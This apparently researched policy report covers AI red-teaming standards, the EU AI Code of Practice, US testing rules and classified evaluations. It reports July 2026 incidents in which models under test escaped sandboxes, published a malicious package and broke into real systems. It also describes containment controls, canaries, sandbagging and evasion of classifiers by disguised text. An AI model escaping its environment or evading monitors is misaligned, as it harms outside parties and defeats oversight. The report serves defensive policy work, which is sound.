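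A related project, 42119-8, may be more specific. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* reports that Singapore proposed this standard on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. According to ISO, it covers systems that take and produce text, and includes methods for interpreting results. A working group has prepared a draft, but it builds on 42119-7, so any delay or disagreement over the basic definitions could affect both standards.

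The number of people involved helps explain the pace. SmartCitiesWorld reported that the committee's meeting in Singapore would bring together more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts, from countries including the United States and China. Even so, another part of the series, which explains how to apply the software-testing standards to AI, came out in November 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2* (2025).

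### What industry groups add

Industry groups need agreement from fewer parties, so they can publish sooner. The Frontier Model Forum's technical reports describe how its member companies assess dangerous capabilities, build safeguards and use outside assessors. The reports show standards writers what competing companies currently do. But they reflect the companies' own view of their practice, and the companies have little reason to propose a method that would often delay their releases.

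MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark gives every model the same large set of harmful prompts, sorted into a dozen hazard categories, and grades the answers automatically. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. Its jailbreak benchmark compares a model's answers to harmful prompts with and without an attack. The difference shows how much the attacks weaken the model's safeguards, which the attack success rate alone does not. Like other fixed tests, the jailbreak benchmark reveals little about how a model would resist new attacks.

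NIST also has a programme that tests models on data their developers have never seen, starting with models that process both images and text, as PYMNTS reports in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, several developers disclosed that models under test had attacked real systems. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* warns against treating the incidents as alike, because their causes differed.

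Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which a model had reached real systems from an outside company's test environment. In one case, the model solved an exercise by publishing a malicious package in a public software registry, and real machines downloaded and ran it. Two of the affected organisations did not notice anything until Anthropic told them.

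OpenAI disclosed a similar failure in a test by Irregular, an evaluation company. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did. The target's invented name happened to match that of a real website, and the model broke into that site. Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to one fault in a single test scenario. Developers that use the same test supplier get comparable results, but a mistake in its tests can affect all of them.

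Agents at OpenAI escaped from another test without any such misconfiguration. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in a proxy that passed their requests to a software registry, and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October of unauthorised actions in training or evaluation. About half of the incidents affected an outside party. He has a commercial interest in the problem because Mitiga sells security services, but his count relies on the developers' own admissions.

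### What the October practices ask of a test environment

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies particularly had in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, which developers often supply for joint tests.

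Before a test, the operator should give the agent only the information, systems and tools that its task requires. The operator should also use disposable infrastructure where possible and allow only network connections on a strict list, routed through a monitored gateway. The agencies single out any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or run a model without supervision. According to National Law Review, they want operators to design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes.

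The operator should also red-team the controls themselves, using both people and AI systems. The agencies advise using AI for this only where a stray action could not harm critical systems. They recommend independent outside auditors. They also want senior leaders to be satisfied with the risk before a run starts, but let those leaders decide how much risk is acceptable.

During the test, the operator should monitor the model, the software that runs it, the host machine and the network. The agent must not be able to alter the logs. Operators can also plant canaries, which are decoys that an agent would touch only if it had escaped its intended environment. Since an agent's output might contain an attack on the monitoring system, the agencies want operators to red-team that system too.

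If something goes wrong, the operator should shut down the affected agent, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence. People should verify the key facts, and a model from a different family should cross-check them. Before restarting, the operator should rebuild the environment and confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions.

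Replaying an incident resembles the retests in UK AISI's work with OpenAI and has a similar limitation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* notes that an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions. A replay can show that a control stops the agent's earlier actions, but the agent may try something else next time.

The network rules would probably have prevented the break-in during Irregular's test, since nobody would have put a stranger's website on the approved list. They would have done less to stop the agents that reached Hugging Face, because those agents escaped through a proxy, a component much like the monitored gateway the agencies recommend. If the gateway has an unknown flaw, an operator has to depend on the monitors, the canaries and a quick shutdown.

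### Cases at the edge of the definition

The agencies centre the practices on the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's rules or controls. National Law Review explains that an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because an attacker directed it. If testers hijack an email agent and it sends a real message to a stranger, that would not be a control incident. The agencies presumably wanted to separate agents that exceed their task from ordinary cyberattacks. TechRadar's contributor sees the exclusion as a blind spot, and it does leave out the type of attack that the public competitions studied most closely. Many of the controls would still help, since a network block works regardless of who gave the instruction.

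Irregular's case is harder to classify. The model attacked the target named in its instructions, but the operator had never meant that name to refer to a real website. The agencies may have intended to cover this case, since their examples of control incidents include exploiting a weakness introduced by human error. Two companies could reasonably report such a case differently, which would make incident counts hard to compare.

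SC Media's commentary also warns that an evaluator may discover, months after a test, that one of its environments was misconfigured, and its customers will want to know which of their runs used it. The author recommends keeping a record for every evaluation, much as software teams record which version ran, with what configuration and on whose approval. The October practices call for logs detailed enough for investigators responding to an incident to reconstruct an agent's actions. Customers would also need records, at least of the configuration, for tests that appeared to go well. The same records would help another laboratory repeat the test.

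The agencies recommend notifying affected parties and sharing details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. Developers have sometimes taken months to do so; OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, according to TechRadar. The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

### How far developers helped to write them

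Developers probably helped, though the published accounts name no companies. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that members of the consortium's Task Group 8 gave feedback, and that the text also draws on CAISI's experience of testing advanced models securely. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says the group is intended for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. Few organisations fit that description, and several of them had just disclosed incidents. Their experience was the most useful to the group, but they also had the most to lose from demanding rules. Without the group's comments or earlier drafts, outsiders can't tell whether it strengthened or softened the text.

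The agencies had started work before the July disclosures. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for better preparation for AI incidents, and Raunak and Cihon (2026) outlined the problem in *AI Incident Management* at a NIST workshop on 14 May, where more than 400 people took part. NIST had described AI systems in its invitation as both targets and sources of risk. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services warned in his abstract that organisations were deploying AI faster than they were updating their incident plans (NIST, 2026). The six groups that NIST announced for the consortium at the end of May did not include one on containing agents, so NIST seems to have added it over the summer.

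The practices came out five months after the workshop, while the ISO project had spent well over a year in drafting. The agencies could move quickly because they were adapting an existing NIST guide to cybersecurity incidents and needed no international vote. It was also easier to agree that an agent under test should not reach the open internet than to agree on how to score a jailbreak.

NIST plans to revise that older guide as well. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Meanwhile, a National Law Review article predicts that the October practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, and that their definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. One of the article's contributors belongs to a consortium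 task force, but the prediction is plausible because a company whose agent escapes from a test will find it harder to argue that nobody could have known what precautions to take.

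## Legal duties to test before a standard exists

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing. The testing must aim to find and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that come with the most advanced capabilities. The article, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, also requires developers to evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art".

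Article 55 took effect in August 2025, before the standardised protocols existed. ISO and IEC had registered their red-teaming project less than four months earlier and were still drafting the specification a year later. Developers trying to comply therefore had no agreed standard for how many attacks to try or how to score them.

The EU's stopgap is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duty began. Torchio and Goodgeri explain in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025) that the Code is meant to help companies comply while outside bodies write the technical standards. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must still show the European Commission by other adequate means that it complies with the duty.

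### Who drafted the Code and who signed it

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 companies, academics, rightsholders, civil society groups and other participants joined the process in September 2024. They discussed successive drafts in four working groups and could send written comments within two weeks of a meeting.

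Developers attended these meetings and also had their own workshops with the experts. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, before the experts had published a draft. The Commission explained that it was holding the workshops because developers were the Code's "main addressees". Foreign public bodies working on AI risk could attend the general meetings as observers.

The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), counts 40 measures in the final text, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter deals with adversarial testing, and it applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The chapter's lead drafters assumed this would cover 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

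*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list. All five companies with CAISI agreements have therefore accepted the European chapter on testing. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that is supposed to help them apply the Code consistently.

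### What signatories promise to test

Before releasing a model in the EU, a signatory must identify its systemic risks, evaluate them and decide whether they are acceptable. It must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text.

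The listed examples of evaluation methods include red teaming, benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps human users. A developer can choose among these when it measures capability, but if its case for release depends on safeguards, it must test them under "adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking or retraining the model to remove its refusals.

Every evaluation must have internal validity (the result is accurate for the test conditions), external validity (the result is informative about behaviour outside those conditions) and reproducibility (repeating the test gives consistent results). Suggested ways to show reproducibility include having an independent group successfully repeat the test and giving the AI Office the data, code and descriptions of the test environment.

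Testers must also be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the developer's risk scenarios. They must guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse during a test. NIST gives similar advice on matching real attackers in its draft misuse guidance, but the commitments of the European chapter's signatories are backed by a legal duty.

The chapter describes in unusual detail what testers need. Where appropriate, a team should have the model version with the fewest safeguards, along with the model's written reasoning and raw numerical outputs. It should also have enough computing power to repeat long tests, and engineers to fix bugs that might hide a capability. For most risks and methods, the chapter considers 20 business days an appropriate minimum testing period.

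Four weeks is enough to run many prepared evaluations and look for faults in the results, but it is short for the cycle of attack, repair and retest that UK AISI carried out with OpenAI from May to August 2025. A developer could give testers 20 days and still leave no time to attack the repaired safeguards, although the chapter requires another risk assessment if the first finds an unacceptable risk.

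### Outside evaluators and reports

Signatories must use independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is no riskier than another model already found acceptable. The second is for a developer that searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. That developer must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether to release its model.

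An evaluator counts as independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. This would presumably exclude a subsidiary, but it is less clear whether it would exclude a testing company that earns much of its revenue from one developer. Many firms with the right skills sell their services to the companies they test.

After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It also may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would itself increase the risk. No known term of the American agreements protects publication as strongly, and the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop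 publishing the tests done under them.

The developer should give the AI Office a report on the model by the day of release. The report must describe the tests, the scoring, the efforts to draw out the model's abilities and the access that testers had. The developer includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation and supplies more on request. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may submit most of the report up to 15 business days late, but it must justify the release straight away.

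OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of their 2025 work with the institutes lacked much of this information. The public may still not see it, because signatories need only publish a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce a systemic risk. Five samples would help a regulator understand the form of a test but would provide little evidence about a rare failure. If an attack works on 2% of attempts, there is about a 90% chance that five random samples contain no success (0.98⁵).

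The table separates what the chapter settles from what it leaves open.

| Matter | Settled in the chapter | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 business days suits most tests | Hours of attack and number of attempts |
| Access | The least-protected version, where appropriate | How much internal information testers need |
| Scoring | The report must describe it | The scoring rule itself |
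| Outside testers | Required unless an exception applies | Which evaluators to appoint |
| Threshold | At least one measurable risk level that the model has not reached | Where the levels lie and which risks are acceptable |

The chapter sets a precise attack budget for stealing a model but not for jailbreaking one. Signatories must protect their models from theft by outside criminals, described as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The same format would work for jailbreaking, where a standard could require testers to simulate, say, three biology graduates with six weeks and €10,000.

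The glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of these advanced models accept as best at a given time, and "state of the art" as the leading work beyond that. Developers' own practices therefore help set the level that the law expects of them. This lets the requirement rise without a new law, which is useful in a field where automated attackers can overtake human ones within a year. But if every company tests lightly, a regulator has to find evidence of something better before it can object.

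### Whether developers wrote their own rules

Campaigners objected to the drafting well before the Code was finished. In *Coded for Privileged Access*, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate lobbying, examined who took part. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of those reportedly invited to the developers' workshops. Some 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to the groups' sources, were not sent the minutes they had been promised.

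In the larger meetings, participants could not unmute themselves, but they could submit questions in advance through an online tool and vote on each other's. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible.

A Commission spokesman denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had engaged "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's description of dedicated workshops for developers.

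Unequal access matters most if it changed the text, and the campaigners' best example concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft asked the drafters to make "large-scale, illegal discrimination" an optional risk, using identical wording in their lobbying papers. The third draft did so, and discrimination is not among the four compulsory risks in the final chapter. The drafters may also have had a legal reason, because the Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities and much weaker systems can discriminate.

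The evidence on testing is more mixed. One participant from a nonprofit told the campaigners that companies had resisted outside evaluation, though much less fiercely than they had resisted the copyright rules. The final chapter still makes outside evaluation the default and specifies access that many testers never get. The companies' pressure may explain the exceptions to this requirement.

The campaigners also complained about the consultants hired to support the drafting. Euronews (2025) reported that the campaigners were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. One consultancy, Wavestone, had won a partnership award from Microsoft, and a think tank in the consortium counted large technology companies among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments. This gave them some influence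 over what the experts read, but drafting the measures would have given them much more.

Companies could also refuse to sign. Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati argue in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that some officials treated the signatures of large US companies as the measure of the Code's success, which gave those companies leverage. Nemitz and Oueslati also say that leading US firms saw the latest version of the text when other participants could not. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that developers had "obtained important concessions".

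The reply is that only the developers knew what was feasible, which is partly true. In 2025, outsiders could not easily tell how long it takes to prepare a version of a model without safeguards, or whether giving testers a model's raw outputs would make the model easier to steal. Rules written without that knowledge might have been impossible to follow, or might have required tests that revealed nothing.

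But this argument doesn't justify the full role that companies had in the drafting. Engineers at Google have no special knowledge of whether large-scale discrimination should count as a systemic risk, which is a political and legal question. Developers also weren't the only people with testing experience. UK AISI and CAISI had already jointly tested two companies' models, and similar public bodies could observe the drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati add that companies often call a rule unworkable and then comply. Google once said it could not handle requests to delete personal information from search results, and it now processes hundreds of thousands a year.

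A better procedure would have been to ask developers for evidence of what they could do and let everyone else see and challenge that evidence. The workshops did the first part, and sharing the minutes would have partly achieved the second.

### What a harmonised standard would change

The Code gives a signatory a recognised way to show that it complies. A harmonised standard would have a stronger legal effect. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission requests and then lists in the EU's official journal. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume it meets the legal duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

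Suppose a harmonised standard required fifty attempts for each malicious email in a test and set a scoring rule. A developer that made fifty attempts could rely on the presumption, and a regulator that thought fifty too few would have to challenge the standard or show that it did not cover the risk. Without a standard, the developer has to defend the number it chose. The presumption gives companies certainty but also a reason to stop at fifty, even after attackers learn to succeed on the hundredth try.

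In 2023, the European Commission asked for a first set of AI standards by April 2025. JTC 21, the European committee responsible for them, missed that deadline and moved its target into 2026. Most duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026, so companies would have had little or no time to adapt to the standards.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing those duties, citing the missing standards as a main reason. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the resulting amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. Slow preparation by national authorities also contributed to the delay, but lawmakers did decide that companies should not have to meet detailed duties before standards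 explained how to meet them.

They made the opposite choice for general-purpose models, keeping Article 55 in force without its standardised protocols and using the Code instead. The difference is defensible because a handful of large developers can work out a method with a regulator, while thousands of smaller companies that sell high-risk systems cannot. The first set of standards would not have supplied those protocols anyway, because the Commission requested it for high-risk systems.

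Moving from a code to a standard would not end the argument about influence either. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) found that civil society organisations made up only 9% of JTC 21's members. It also reported that large technology companies wanted Europe to adopt ISO and IEC standards, which the group says often conflict with the AI Act. Companies can afford to send experts to years of committee meetings, and the resulting standard is harder to challenge than the Code.

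### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers had a duty to test for a year before the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrective steps and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has comparable powers.

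The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety and security, including independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

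The questions about outside evaluation are the most useful for testing practice, because the answers should show which developers appointed evaluators, how much access the evaluators got and which developers relied on an exception. Under Article 91, the Commission can request any information it needs to check compliance with Article 55, and it can fine a developer for a misleading answer. If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can carry out its own evaluation under Article 92.

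By mid-September, the Commission was building secure test environments and discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). No details of the models or methods were given. The summer's incidents had strengthened the case for the Commission to have its own facilities, and a Commission spokesman said it was high time that developers got their most advanced models under control. The Commission faces the same risk as developers, since an agent that escapes from a regulator's environment can do as much damage as one that escapes from a company's.

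Staffing may be a tighter limit than equipment. The lead drafters of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and to copy UK AISI's faster hiring and higher pay. The office can now also consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel can advise on whether a company's test was sound, but repeating the test takes full-time engineers.

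In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many safety incidents had occurred, how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and the answers may show whether the companies met that deadline.

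In an open letter that month, several AI safety groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results, and to move from questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Their criticism fairly describes the first months. Starting with questions is still reasonable, because a regulator without an agreed test method would struggle to defend a fine that depended on its own choice of attacks.

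### State laws in the United States

The American agreements with CAISI are voluntary, so legal duties have come from the states. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not specify how to attack a model, how long to keep trying or what rate of successful attacks is too high.

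Singer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that SB 53 deliberately lets companies design their own practices because they hold much of the technical expertise. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues argue that AI changes so quickly that early rules could lock in ineffective methods, but that waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. Laws that make companies disclose evidence should help legislators write better rules later.

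California's approach avoids a problem with Article 55 because it doesn't require companies to follow protocols that nobody has written. Under it, officials can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but they can't easily compare its results with a competitor's. The Carnegie paper says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

Two other California bills concern the certifiers and auditors of AI developers. SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. This resembles the European presumption of conformity, except that each private body could have written its own requirements. Competition between these bodies might have produced better tests, or it might have rewarded whichever body was easiest to satisfy. AB 1405, also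 in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence. Such rules can exclude auditors with a financial interest in the result, but they do not specify what auditors should measure.

New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to SB 53, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. None of these state measures specifies how to red-team a model. The European chapter does not either, but it goes considerably further than the states on access, time and the use of outside testers.

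Under a law modelled on SB 53, an auditor would most obviously check a developer against the framework that the developer wrote for itself. This would show whether the company kept its commitments, but not whether they were strong enough. A company that promised ten attempts per attack and made all ten would pass, even if the eleventh would have worked. Illinois has until 2028 to find a better standard, and NIST's guidance or the ISO and IEC specification could supply part of one if they are finished by then.

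## Tests with classified content

Under the European Code of Practice, a developer can show that a test is reproducible by having an independent group repeat it. Few groups could repeat a test built on nuclear weapons secrets, or on the methods an intelligence agency uses to break into foreign networks. Secrecy rules may stop the agency from showing its questions to the company whose model it tests, and the company guards its model and its users' conversations. So neither can check the whole method, because the company can't judge whether the questions were sound and the agency can't see how the product behaves with real users.

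CAISI's agreements of May 2026 allow tests in classified settings, but the public knows little about how these tests work. An earlier collaboration on nuclear weapons is easier to study because Anthropic published an account of it.

### From secret findings to a shareable list

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Its experts looked for ways people could abuse the model, for instance to develop a weapon. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed nobody had used such an advanced model in a top secret environment before. The NNSA then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot due to run until February 2025.

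Once the model was in a secure environment, NNSA staff could presumably draw on classified knowledge in their questions without exposing it. But Anthropic still couldn't build a defence against a danger that the NNSA wasn't allowed to describe.

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how the NNSA kept its findings secret but still gave the company a list of risk indicators to work from. The NNSA drew up the list after a year of red teaming, to separate potentially worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. A hypothetical list might name a combination of topics that a physics student rarely needs, without explaining why a weapons designer would need it.

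Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier. To test it, they needed conversations whose correct labels they already knew. The NNSA couldn't supply classified ones, and Anthropic didn't want to hand over its users' chats. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated more than 300 artificial ones, some harmful and some benign. The number comes from FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then used this feedback to refine the classifier, and the two sides repeated the process.

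### What the error rates mean

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. It labelled the other 5.2% benign, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic also reports that 96.2% of all the labels were correct.

All the errors were missed harmful prompts. The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts and had an overall error rate of 3.8%, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful (0.038 ÷ 0.052). If there were exactly 300 prompts, about 219 would have been harmful and 81 benign, and the classifier would have missed about 11.

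Eighty-one benign prompts are too few to support a claim of no false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of benign conversations would still make no errors on 81 of them about one time in twenty. Even a much lower false-alarm rate would matter in real use, where harmful conversations are presumably a tiny minority. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations about nuclear topics are harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch about 95 harmful conversations and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

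The classifier raised false alarms once Anthropic began using it on a portion of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic has a second step, in which software summarises several flagged conversations together, and the added context showed that these were harmless. Anthropic says the classifier performs well on real traffic but gives no error rates for that traffic.

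The miss rate is also likely to be higher against a determined attacker. Anthropic describes its artificial prompts as clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, whereas CAISI and UK AISI got past Anthropic's other classifiers in 2025 by disguising harmful text. The closest thing to an adversarial test of the nuclear classifier was unplanned. Anthropic's red team, unaware that the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts, and the classifier flagged them. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts the team sent or whether it tried to disguise them.

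The NNSA could have run its own classified prompts through a copy of the classifier in a secure environment and returned only a score. That would have tested the classifier on prompts its builders had never seen. Anthropic does not mention such a test in its account.

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, doubts that the classifier serves any purpose. In the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she calls Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

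Her argument is strong against the concern that Claude might leak a secret design, but weaker against the concern that a model could help someone combine public facts or correct a mistake, which requires no secrets. The NNSA's year of red teaming should have shown how much help Claude could give, but Anthropic doesn't report the result, and the NNSA may not be free to. Outsiders can therefore tell that Anthropic and the NNSA found a workable way to build a safeguard together, but not how much danger it prevents.

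Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. The approach should transfer fairly easily, since another company could generate its own prompts from the same indicators.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The White House responded with an order on AI and cybersecurity, which President Trump signed on 2 June. He had called off an earlier signing because, CBS News reports, he didn't want the government to slow innovation.

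Section 3 sets up a classified test. In the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the official text, it has three parts.

In the first part of the order, Trump instructs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Read strictly, this means the Director sets the threshold, but most commentators take it to mean that he also decides which models cross it. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

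The second part concerns a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered, and could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "trusted partners". The developer could also help the government choose these partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would receive the model early and use it to strengthen their defences. The public release might come weeks later.

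The third part rules out reading the section as authority for a mandatory licence or any other compulsory approval before release.

NIST has only an advisory role, through the Secretary of Commerce. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), considers it notable that an intelligence agency has final authority rather than a civilian body like NIST.

### A test of skill, not of safeguards

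The order's benchmark evaluates a model's capabilities, such as finding an unknown flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it, but does not by itself test safeguards.

Suppose two companies submit equally skilled models. One model's safeguards resist months of attack, while a well-known jailbreak defeats the other's in an afternoon. If the NSA tests both with safeguards off, they get the same score and designation, although the second is far more dangerous to release. If it tests them with safeguards on, a low score might mean that a model lacked the skill or that its safeguards blocked the answer. The testing method has to specify whether safeguards are on or off, but the government has not published that method.

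Government testers could still try to break the safeguards during the 30 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says that participating companies may face more probing questions about their red-teaming results. But section 3 does not require anyone to attack a safeguard, repair it and attack it again. Testing under the order leads to a label that determines who gets the model first, whereas testing in the nuclear case led to a new defence.

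The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps in coverage if large developers decline to take part, if the agencies define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Gathering sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days to complete the benchmark and the framework. On 3 August, a White House official told Reuters that the administration had settled the details of the tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The official didn't immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report results. The White House also hadn't disclosed when companies would begin using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details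 under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, but some of its contents have reached the press. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies can submit closed models for review on agreed security terms, and that the text expressly places no restrictions on open models after their release. This leaves out the leading Chinese models, many of which anyone can download. A developer in China would have little reason to volunteer anyway, and the government can test a downloadable model without permission. But it can do so only after the model's release, and the framework's purpose is to test models before release.

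In late August, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was in extensive talks with developers, but he named no companies. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on government computers or getting access for security tests of classified networks, and that his remarks didn't establish whether the programme was fully operating.

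The first confirmed review followed within days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra before release. He called the process productive and said that OpenAI "of course" took part, though the review was voluntary (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* relays the interview). He didn't disclose the result, and it isn't clear from the published accounts how long the review took or whether the NSA designated Astra a covered model. OpenAI had already classed Astra's cyber capability as critical, so the benchmark would have been more useful for a model whose status was in doubt.

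The framework may also affect testing abroad, since the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US officials had tested them. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek summary of Politico's report, attributes the request to the National Cyber Director's office. A senior official described it as American policy for every new frontier model, meant to give the government time to secure American systems first. The order doesn't mention foreign governments, and in mid-October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with them.

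### How voluntary the reviews are

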